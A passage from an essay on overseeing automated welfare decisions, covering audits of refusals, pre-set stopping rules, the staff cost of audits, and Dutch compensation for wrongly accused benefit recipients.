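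Agencies can also follow what happens to people after a refusal. If many reapply within two months and are approved on the same facts, their first refusals were probably wrong. For home care, an agency could check whether people with low scores are hospitalized more often than expected. Such figures are harder to interpret than an audit, since people's circumstances change and some would have gone to hospital anyway. But they can reveal needs that neither the form nor the audit covered.

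### Deciding in advance when to stop

An audit helps only if someone acts on it. Robodebt went ahead despite warning signs in its pilot. Under a stopping rule, an agency commits before launch to switching off part of a system if its results pass a set limit.

For example, an agency might tolerate wrongful denials in 5% of automatic refusals and audit 200 refusals a month. If exactly 5% are wrong, an audit will find about 10 mistakes on average, and the chance of finding 17 or more is about 2.4%. The agency could therefore suspend automatic refusals whenever an audit finds 17 or more. If 20% were wrong, the first audit would almost certainly trigger a suspension. At an error rate of 8%, a monthly audit would more often than not find fewer than 17, so the agency should also add up the results over several months.

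Some British authorities have stopped systems that performed badly, though Dent doesn't mention any limits set beforehand. Hackney Council in London halted a pilot to identify at-risk families because the information wasn't good enough. Bristol dropped a system for rating the fraud risk of benefit claims because it didn't save staff as much time as they had expected. By contrast, Dent reports that two-thirds of the claims flagged by a national system for finding housing benefit fraud were genuine. The government spent millions on investigations without reducing fraud or saving money, so even an agency concerned only with its budget would have wanted a rule for stopping the system.

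If the agency switches off the whole system, staff have to decide every case and people with simple claims wait longer. The agency can avoid much of this by suspending only the automatic refusals and leaving the approvals running, as long as the audits show that the approvals are sound.

### Who waits while the agency corrects itself

Auditing 400 refusals would take 1,200 hours, enough time to decide 1,800 ordinary claims at 40 minutes each. Some of the people making those claims are also in urgent need, so an agency with a long backlog might audit only 100 refusals and accept a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

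An audit can also save time later. If 50 of the 80 mistakes come from one outdated employment database, the agency can search for every refusal that relied on it. If there are 2,000 such refusals, reopening them takes 6,000 hours and should correct about 1,250 of the 2,000 wrongful denials. Reopening all 10,000 refusals would take 30,000 hours. The other 750 or so people who were wrongly denied still have to appeal or wait until the agency finds another pattern.

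Setting a legal deadline doesn't give an agency the staff to meet it. Dutch parents can claim penalty payments when the agency decides too late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. Deciding which cases to handle first is also difficult. The ministry has given priority to about 2,500 objections about whether someone was a victim at all, while one member of parliament suggested taking the simple cases first. That would help more people by any given date, but it could leave the families with the most complicated losses until last.

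When an agency's own records identify the people it harmed, it can compensate them without requiring an application. The Dutch ministry does this for recipients of rent, healthcare or child benefits whom officials wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence. The ministry contacts them itself, and about 4,800 had received compensation this way by the end of 2025.
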